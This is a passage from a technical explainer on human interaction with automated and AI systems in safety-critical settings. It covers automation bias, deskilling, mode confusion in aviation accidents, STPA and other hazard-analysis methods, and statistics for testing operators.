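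This reply is convincing about the experiment, but it doesn't establish the effect among experts, which Wickens and colleagues call an open question. A company that wants to claim safety credit for its control-room crew has to test that crew with the automation itself failing, because student experiments can't determine how much credit to give and the nuclear study doesn't show that expert crews are immune to the effect.

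### Loss of skill

An operator may notice a failure and still be unable to handle it. Bainbridge observed that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

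Knowledge of the plant also fades, and knowledge of its current state takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in seconds has no time to do this. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

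*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) gives some evidence that doctors lose skill after working with modern AI. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, when working without AI. The rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, across 1,443 examinations.

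The before-and-after comparison is observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried, or because their patients had fewer. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the original rate. Yet *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials consistently find higher detection rates with AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive without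 the highlighting.

*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a clinical commentary, also advises caution about the result. Some evidence from beginners points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. The sample was very small and the comparison was retrospective. Both results can be right, because a beginner may learn from the highlighting what an adenoma looks like, while an expert who already knows may search less carefully.

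Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice where that is impractical. She pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get practice on the job. A company that automates to save on skilled staff may not have budgeted for this training.

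### How a more accurate AI can raise the risk

Suppose two people inspect every weld in a pipeline, and each of them misses 20% of dangerous cracks. If they work independently, a crack goes undetected only when both miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The company replaces one inspector with an AI system that misses only 10% of cracks. If the remaining inspector still works independently, the result improves:

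0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

Now suppose the inspector sees the AI's result first and looks less carefully at welds it has passed. If the inspector misses 80% of the cracks that the AI misses, the result is worse than before:

0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

The share of undetected cracks has doubled, although the AI misses half as many as the person it replaced, because the inspector now misses 80% of the cracks that the AI misses. Inexperienced radiologists had a similar error rate when they were given wrong suggestions, though they were doing a different task. The risk rises if the inspector misses more than 40% of the cracks that the AI misses, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in about 55% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

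The effect on risk also depends on what the AI replaces. A single inspector with no second check would miss 20% of cracks, so adding the AI would reduce the risk even with heavy over-reliance. Two human inspectors may not be independent either, because a faint crack is hard for anyone to see. If the second inspector misses 40% of the cracks that the first one misses, together they miss 8%, and the change to AI makes no difference. A company needs to measure how often both checks miss the same crack, before and after the change, because the AI's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the risk has changed.

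### Under-reliance

People also make the opposite error and reject automation when it is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that research on decision support first focused on blind trust, but that people now often overrule good advice.

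A randomised trial from 2024 illustrates that people don't always accept the help available to them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who used the model may have done worse than the model alone partly because they had to write their own questions, whereas the researchers wrote its prompt when it worked alone.

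How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately, because someone who always agrees also accepts every error. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. The clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but how appropriately they relied on it varied. Besides automation bias, the researchers identified self-anchoring, in which people stick with their first judgement. A useful test therefore needs separate counts of the wrong advice people accepted and the correct advice they refused.

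An operator who ignores a correct alarm after many false ones reduces the risk no more than one who never hears it.

### Remedies and their costs

Explanations of the AI's reasoning are a popular remedy for overreliance, meant to help people notice when that reasoning is bad. Across experiments with 7,706 participants in total, people who received AI advice with an explanation performed only slightly better than those who received the advice alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

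Explanations work better when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a series of experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. Anyone can see whether a highlighted route crosses a wall, but a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis may take as much work to check as the diagnosis itself.

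Confidence displays show the AI's confidence in each answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that people followed the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But the joint decisions became no more accurate. People can improve on a low-confidence answer only if they have information the AI lacks, and in that experiment they mostly had the same information. A display also gives no warning when the AI is wrong but its confidence is high. For example, a camera system might misidentify a gloved hand in a press with high confidence.

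Forcing people to think first has reduced over-reliance more reliably. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

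Requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can also turn over-reliance into under-reliance. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who interpreted X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A first look without the AI would make the weld inspector's judgement independent again, as the 2% figure requires, but only if the company also investigates every crack the AI reports and the inspector rejects. Otherwise the inspector could overrule the AI on cracks it had correctly found. The extra investigations take time, and the inspector can no longer save effort by skipping welds the AI has passed.

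In an experiment on choosing job applicants, people showed less automation bias after a warning that the system could make errors. They also showed less when they saw more detailed data instead of summary scores, but the data takes longer to read than the scores, which matters when an operator has minutes to respond.

Training works best when it includes failures of the automated system. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid make errors during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. General instruction about AI may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work in which language models brought larger benefits alongside AI-literacy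 training. But the doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of such training, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse they might have done without the training.

Trainers can't simulate failures they haven't imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for diagnosis instead of fixed responses. She thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

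## What is automation surprise?

An automation surprise is when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. The definition goes back to a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) gives the example of an aircraft that flies through its target altitude without levelling off. Even an operator who watches a system closely can misjudge what it will do next because their mental model (their idea of how it works) is wrong.

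Many automation surprises come from mode confusion, in which the system is in a different operating mode from the one its user believes it is in. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain in an MD-88 simulator had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed a limit on the climb, and chose a climb rate. Some way above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began its levelling-off routine, which disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the limit was already disarmed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and levelled off at about 5,500.

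The captain was operating the autopilot and noticed the overshoot at once, so he wasn't complacent. His diagnosis was still wrong, because the limit had armed and the autopilot had later removed it.

Nothing in the autopilot had broken either. Woods and Sarter report that designers often respond to such cases by pointing out that the system performed as designed. They also found that crews seldom notice the mismatch from their displays and usually discover it when the aircraft does something odd, which may leave too little time to recover. A safety analysis that relies on a pilot's response has to measure the available response time from the moment of discovery.

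### Causes

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions were present in the MD-88 simulator. The autopilot changed mode by itself, and the only sign that the limit had gone was that a small display window changed from "ALT" to blank.

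Another cause is a control that does different things in different modes. On the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees, about 800 feet per minute at a typical approach speed, could set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute by using the knob in the wrong mode. SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, lists this as a possible error by the crew.

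Automation can also hide a growing problem until it can no longer compensate for it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the controls further and further to the left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames accidents of this kind on poor feedback rather than too much automation. A human first officer holding the controls would probably have mentioned that the aircraft kept pulling to one side. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a US Department of Transportation report, lists the same accident under over-reliance. Both descriptions fit, since the crew watched the instruments too little and the autopilot did not signal that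 they should watch more closely.

Poor feedback does the most harm in an emergency. As problems in an aircraft or plant get worse, people have to monitor more, work out more and tell each other more, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. If the automation is awkward to query or redirect, it adds to the crew's work when they are already busiest.

### A worked example

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes both the MD-88 autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines. A state machine is a set of states and rules for how inputs move the system between them. The tables below simplify the paper's state machines and begin after the pilot has armed the limit. Each cell gives the next state.

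The autopilot has four states:

| Autopilot's state | Pilot sets a climb rate | Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing with limit | No change | Levelling off | Level |
| Levelling off | Climbing without limit | No change | Level |
| Climbing without limit | No change | No change | No change |
| Level | Climbing without limit | No change | No change |

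The pilot's model has only three, because it leaves out the levelling-off routine:

| State in the pilot's model | Pilot sets a climb rate | Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing with limit | No change | No change | Level |
| Climbing without limit | No change | No change | No change |
| Level | Climbing without limit | No change | No change |

This simpler model is reasonable. In it, one control determines how the aircraft climbs and another determines where the climb stops. Here are the same inputs run through both machines:

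| Step | Input | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot sets a climb rate | Climbing with limit | Climbing with limit | Yes |
| 2 | Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | Climbing with limit | Yes, since both will stop at 5,000 feet |
| **3** | **Pilot sets a climb rate** | **Climbing without limit** | **Climbing with limit** | **No: they diverge here** |
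| 4 | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Climbing without limit | Level | No, and the pilot now sees it |

The pilot takes the same action at steps 1 and 3, but at step 3 that action removes the limit. The error becomes visible only at step 4, when the aircraft is already passing its assigned altitude and may be entering airspace assigned to someone else.

People need a simpler model than the engineers', so the missing state is not a fault in the pilot's model. That model would have worked if the levelling-off routine had kept the limit in force.

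### Finding surprises automatically

A person can run four inputs by hand, but a real cockpit allows far too many sequences to try. Rushby used model checking, in which a program explores every state the two machines can reach together. The analyst writes down the condition that should always hold:

pilot believes there is a limit = limit is armed, or autopilot is levelling off

The program, called Murphi, tries the inputs in every order, stops when the two sides of this condition differ, and prints the inputs that led there. On a 1990s desktop computer, it took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain.

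The method is also useful for checking repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same flaw by hand and proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached it. When Rushby made that change, Murphi found a new surprise. Pressing the altitude-hold button during the climb now cancelled the limit, although the pilot's model still included it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but their manual analysis didn't report this one. Rushby corrected it and found another surprise. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during levelling-off would believe the limit was gone, but the aircraft would still level off. After a third change, the program found no mismatch.

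Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about the limit flip at random, which produced many mismatches. When the design included a light showing whether the limit was armed, and the pilot checked it before each action, no mismatches remained after anything the pilot did. This result assumes that the pilot looks at the light, which the program can't test.

Other limits are harder to remove. The program compares the design with one mental model, which an analyst has to guess or take from training manuals, so finding no mismatch rules out surprises only for pilots who think that way. Rushby notes that the method doesn't detect problems caused by overloaded attention or difficulty recalling the right model. The design also has to be simple enough to describe as a finite set of states, and he didn't know whether his description matched the real MD-88. *Example of a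 Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with simulations of pilots and aircraft to cover behaviour that unfolds over time.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012). According to the French investigators, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the readings were briefly inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit, and the copilots' control inputs then destabilised the aircraft.

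In the normal mode, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, but they don't in the mode called alternate law. One copilot read out the message about alternate law, yet the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up until the wings stalled. He may still have expected the computers to prevent a stall, although nobody can establish that from the recordings.

The stall warning also behaved unexpectedly during the descent. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Anyone who expected the warning to stop when things improved would have concluded that lowering the nose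 was a mistake. The crew had also not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

A single mode change misled the pilot of Asiana flight 214 on approach to San Francisco in July 2013. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to bring it down. The autopilot started to climb instead, because the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. He was counting on it to hold the approach speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots. A feature that normally activates the autothrottle when an aircraft gets too slow doesn't work in that mode.

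The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor the airspeed. It also found that the pilot had misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interacted, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately. Reliance on automation was probably one reason nobody monitored the airspeed. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it, so surprise and over-reliance can reinforce each other.

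Safety specialists disagree about where to look for the cause of such accidents. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts an account based on the individual's thinking with one in which people and automation make sense of a situation together. The first suggests correcting the pilot's mental model through training, while the second also involves examining why nothing in the cockpit corrected that model sooner. Woods and Sarter favour the second approach, and their interviews suggest one reason: training departments taught pilots basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job.

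### Surprise with learned systems

An engineer can list every mode of a conventional autopilot. A driving system based on machine learning may also have a few explicit modes, such as off, on and requesting a takeover, and a model checker could search those. But within "on", the car's behaviour depends on a trained network whose responses nobody has written down. A driver who has seen the car slow for ten roundabouts will expect it to slow for the next one, but has no list of modes to check that expectation against.

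Software updates can also make a correct mental model wrong overnight, even though the buttons and screen stay the same. The system's behaviour may change even without an update. TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, raises concerns about data drift, in which the inputs come to differ from the training data because of the season, the lighting or a replacement sensor. Performance then degrades without any mode change that a display could show. In aviation, Alves and colleagues warn that an adaptive system's representation of the aircraft's state may come to differ from the crew's understanding of it.

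People also tend to assume that what is easy for them is easy for the machine, so a driver might watch the car carefully in fog and relax on a clear, straight road. But TR 5469 describes how image changes too small for people to notice can completely alter a network's output. Attackers can make such changes deliberately, and sensor noise or a hardware fault might have a similar effect by chance. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, including at highway speed. The complaints are evidence that drivers were surprised, but they don't establish how often the braking happens per mile or whether a learned component was responsible.

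The machine can also be right and the person wrong. In an example from TR 5469, a car drives very cautiously because the road is covered with black ice, which the driver can't see. The driver doesn't understand why the car is so slow and takes over. If the driver then speeds up and crashes, the takeover that a safety analysis counts as protection has caused the accident. The example is hypothetical, and TR 5469 gives no figures for how often drivers take over for such reasons. Cockpit studies can't provide them, because professional pilots train on a particular aircraft, while most drivers learn what their car does by using it.

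A message such as "ice ahead" might keep that driver from intervening. TR 5469 also suggests a simulation that shows a human supervisor the likely outcome of each choice, although a driver may not have time to consult one. It warns that too much information can confuse people, and that a system's explanation of its own decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate.

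## How are hazards of human-AI interaction found, reduced and tested?

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what happens if each part fails. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system or process step by step, predicts how each step could fail, and scores each failure by how likely it is, how severe it would be and how easily someone would detect it. This method tends to miss automation surprises and over-reliance, because they can lead to an accident even when every part meets its specification.

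Thomas (2018) describes a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed on landing in Warsaw in September 1993. The software allowed reverse thrust only once sensors detected that the aircraft was on the ground. The conditions included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reversers didn't deploy for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

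*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar case from Moscow in 2012, in which the crew's expectations made things worse. A Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind, and its thrust reversers didn't deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

An AI system that advises a plant operator could contribute to an accident of this kind. Suppose it reads a chemical reactor's sensors and every few minutes proposes how far to open the cooling valve. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and the control system moves the valve.

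### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst asks how a controller, either a person or a program, might give an unsafe command even though nothing has broken. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a policy summary from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends such techniques because traditional approaches often fail to capture human-machine interactions.

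The analysis starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the reactor, the loss is an injury from an explosion and the hazard is a temperature above the safe limit. The analyst then draws the control loop:

operator → control system → cooling valve → reactor → sensors → AI and operator's screen → operator

The drawing can already show a weakness. For example, if the temperature on the operator's screen comes through the AI, the operator has no separate way to check the AI's proposals.

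Next, the analyst lists the unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds and claim that no others are possible.

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the operator |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not increase the cooling while the reaction is speeding up |
| Provided | Accepts a proposal to reduce the cooling while the reaction is speeding up |
| Wrong time or order | Increases the cooling only when the reactor is already too hot for it to help |
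| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Ends the extra cooling before the reaction has slowed |

Each row describes the true state of the reactor. The analyst considers the operator's beliefs about that state in the next step, because a false belief is one possible cause of the action. The analyst keeps every row even if the reactor has an automatic trip, since STPA considers the worst case and doesn't assume that other safeguards will work.

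To find the causes, the analyst compares the operator's mental model of the AI and the reactor with the facts. The handbook's appendix on this step warns, for example, that people tend to assume that the system has carried out their commands. The table applies the same reasoning to the valve.

| The operator believes | In fact | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has allowed for today's raw material | Its training data contained nothing like it | The system marks every proposal made outside the conditions in its training data |
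| The proposal reflects the current temperature | The readings behind it are ten minutes old | The system withdraws proposals after two minutes |
| The valve has opened | The control system blocked the command | The screen shows the measured valve position |

Analysts can overlook causes when they build scenarios in STPA, and beginners often get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

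The loop can also extend beyond the control room. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine learning, includes training, human oversight and government regulation among the controllers. At the plant, a manager who gives the operator six other units to watch is also taking a control action, which may be unsafe.

### Misuse and performance limits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) publishes ISO 21448, a car industry standard for hazards that arise without a fault, from a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults that stop a function from working as intended, on the assumption that the function is otherwise safe. In ISO 21448, a "triggering condition" is what turns such a gap or limit into dangerous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency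 braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

Misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend, and the standard divides it into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the car, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes such behaviour harder to control or the accident more severe. The standard's example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system steers.

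ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its distinction between direct and indirect misuse is also useful for the valve. An operator who follows the AI during start-up commits direct misuse, because the AI was trained only on steady production. Accepting every proposal without reading it is indirect misuse. It doesn't make the AI's errors more frequent, but it means nobody catches them. The two kinds of misuse need different remedies. A lock that disables the AI during start-up prevents the direct misuse, but it doesn't stop an operator from accepting proposals unread at other times.

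The standard also makes the designer responsible for foreseeable inattention. Suppose a Level 2 car has a camera to detect inattentive drivers. In ISO's account, a crash happens only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. The camera's failure counts as a shortcoming of the car, so an analysis that blames only the driver is incomplete. The standard doesn't cover deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

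### Use-related risk analysis

Medical device makers start from the user's tasks. Their usability standard, IEC 62366-1, requires them to identify how people could use a device wrongly and what harm could follow. A "use error" is an action, or a failure to act, whose result differs from what the maker intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply that the user was at fault. Analysts generally rank use errors by the severity of the harm, because they seldom have reliable figures for how often people make them.

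For the valve, such an analysis might look like this:

| Task | Use error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read the proposal | Confuses this reactor with the one next to it | Wrong cooling for both reactors |
| Check the temperature | Skips the check because the AI is usually right | A wrong proposal takes effect and the reactor overheats |
| Change the setting | Types 7% instead of 70% | The reactor loses most of its cooling |
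| Confirm the result | Leaves the screen before the valve has moved | A stuck valve goes unnoticed |

A list of tasks helps an analyst notice details such as the typing error, which someone looking at the whole control loop could easily miss. But the list covers only what the user does, so it stays the same if the supplier changes the AI overnight. STPA is more likely to reveal that problem because the analyst can include the supplier in the loop as another controller.

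### What recent analyses found

A radiotherapy team at Massachusetts General Hospital applied STPA to a system that replans treatment from a new scan while the patient is on the table. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) identified 496 unsafe control actions for 119 control actions. Most came from interactions between staff and the system, and few from system failures. The most frequent causes were distraction or omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). Existing checks would reliably detect about half of the unsafe actions, and the team looked for ways to reduce the other 239.

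The team chose more automation less often than any other remedy. The workflow was already highly automated, and many unsafe actions came from people not reviewing its output. The team relied instead on trained staff, peer review and a short meeting before each treatment. These percentages are shares of the causes the analysts thought of, so they don't measure how often anything went wrong. The team couldn't measure whether its remedies reduced errors, because treatments began before the analysis was finished.

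*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a prototype robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't do this themselves because of the radiation. The study used STPA to analyse the people's actions, treating radiographers and patients separately, and a second method based on guide words such as "early" and "omission" to analyse the robot's actions. Radiographers might trust the robot too much or trigger the X-ray before the patient was stable, and patients might move unexpectedly or fail to mention discomfort. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or a misreading of the robot's state, with no component failure.

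In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) list hazards of AI-assisted diagnosis that include over-reliance (automation bias), under-reliance (aversion to algorithms) and unclear explanations. They propose comparing several methods of explaining the AI's output and treating disagreement between them as a warning sign. That comparison can flag a doubtful explanation, but it can't show whether a doctor would then rely on the AI less.

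STPA has also been applied to public administration. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers a caseworker who is meant to act as a safeguard, with the power to overturn an AI's recommendations, but who fails to overturn a wrong one. This is an unsafe control action of the "not provided" kind, and a citizen could lose benefits as a result.

These studies show that STPA produces long lists of plausible hazards, but they don't show that the lists are complete. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did, and more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would deserve more weight. Foote and colleagues cite a radiotherapy comparison, co-written by Leveson, which concluded more cautiously that STPA and FMEA should not be expected to give the same results. STPA users need to check their results against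 incidents, as another radiotherapy team did when it compared its FMEA with a year of incident reports and found several failures the analysis had missed.

### Requirements a designer can verify

Hazard analyses often produce rules that can't be tested. For example, one constraint in the diagnosis study is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed an AI model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. These are sensible goals, but designers need rules that state a condition and a measurable result.

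The mammography robot's original specification required it to respond to the radiographer's commands in under one second. After the analysis, Stefanakos and colleagues changed this so that the robot carries out a command only once it has started up fully, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies once all three conditions are met. They also added a waiting period after each change of posture and a fresh check after any interruption. A tester can check each rule by giving a command too early and watching whether the robot moves.

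For the valve, the limit on the AI's authority follows from the time the operator needs. Suppose the reactor normally runs 10°C below its limit, and each percentage point of lost cooling heats it by 0.1°C per minute. After a wrong reduction, the time until the reactor reaches its limit is:

10 ÷ (0.1 × percentage points) = 100 ÷ percentage points, in minutes

A reduction of 5 points leaves 20 minutes, while one of 20 points leaves 5 minutes. If operators need 4 minutes to notice and respond, and restored cooling needs 3 minutes to take effect, a single proposal may reduce the cooling by at most 14 points. The control system also has to limit the total over several proposals, because three small reductions can be as dangerous as a large one.

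The requirements change as the AI takes over more of the work:

| Requirement | AI proposes, operator confirms | AI acts unless the operator objects | AI acts with nobody supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed limits | Warning on each unfamiliar proposal | Warning before the change takes effect | No reader, so the system must detect its limits and stop |
| Time to respond | Proposal waits for an answer | Delay long enough for a slow but realistic response | None |
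| Limit on authority | Backs up the operator's check | Leaves time to correct a missed objection | Has to keep the reactor safe by itself |
| Engagement check | Occasional test that the operator reads proposals | Frequent, because silence looks the same as approval | None |
| Independent information | Separate temperature reading | Separate reading with its own alarm | Separate sensor for the automatic trip |
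| If the person does nothing | Valve stays put and the trip remains active | Only small changes go ahead | Safe behaviour in every foreseeable case |

Requirements for displays, response times and engagement checks matter most in the middle column, where the safety case still depends on an operator who has little to do. Fewer or none of them apply when nobody supervises. Requirements for limits on the AI's authority and for safe behaviour without human action increase with each level of autonomy. Even in the first column, leaving the valve where it is won't always be safe, because the reaction may speed up before the operator answers a proposal for more cooling.

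### Testing with people

A tester can check a time limit or a locked valve without any operators. But to find out whether operators notice a dangerous proposal, the designer has to test a sample of them and estimate how the rest would perform.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all operators would succeed. The chance that *n* randomly chosen operators all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. If everyone in the test succeeds, the 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

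*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Participants, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group for a medical device's final test. A test of that size can reveal serious design problems, but even if all 15 participants in a group succeed, the failure rate among users could still be nearly one in five.

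To support the usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten, a plant needs 29 successes in 29 attempts. One failure lowers the bound on the success rate to about 85%, and the plant would then need 46 participants with no more than that one failure to show 90%. The easiest controllability class for cars assumes that 99% of drivers succeed. Showing that rate takes 299 successes in 299 attempts, and few plants employ that many operators. Testing the same 30 people ten times doesn't solve the problem, because the formula requires independent results and someone who misses a warning once may tend to miss it again.

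The formula accounts only for random variation in who takes part, so a test in unrealistic conditions can give a precise but wrong answer. The most common distortion is that participants expect a failure. People who know they are in a safety test watch the screen more closely and have often planned their response. At work, the same operator might see thousands of good proposals before a dangerous one. If 95% of operators catch the error when they expect it and 60% when they don't, adding participants to the test gives a more precise estimate of the 95%, not of the 60% that applies at work.

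A better test lets people work normally for a long time before anything goes wrong. In the 1993 flight simulation experiment, monitoring had deteriorated after about 20 minutes, so a ten-minute test would probably miss the effect. Participants also need to be doing their usual other tasks, and the simulated failure has to produce all the symptoms of a real one. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not reproduce them all. Only the first failure is a true surprise, so each person gives one usable result, which makes large samples expensive.

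The test should include correct proposals too, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would pass.

### Whether to put a number on human error

Safety engineers disagree about whether to convert these results into failure probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that such probabilities make sense only for events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and that software and human behavior do not follow one. An operator's mistake often has a cause that a designer can remove, such as a misleading display. Assigning the mistake a probability of one in ten can make it look like a fixed property of people. STPA therefore produces requirements and no probabilities.

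Numerical estimates of operator error help the reactor's owner decide between a SIL 2 and a SIL 3 trip, because the choice depends on how much the operator reduces the risk. Methods such as THERP at least make the assumed reduction explicit. Without a figure, the owner still has to choose a trip and may fall back on the conventional factor of 10.

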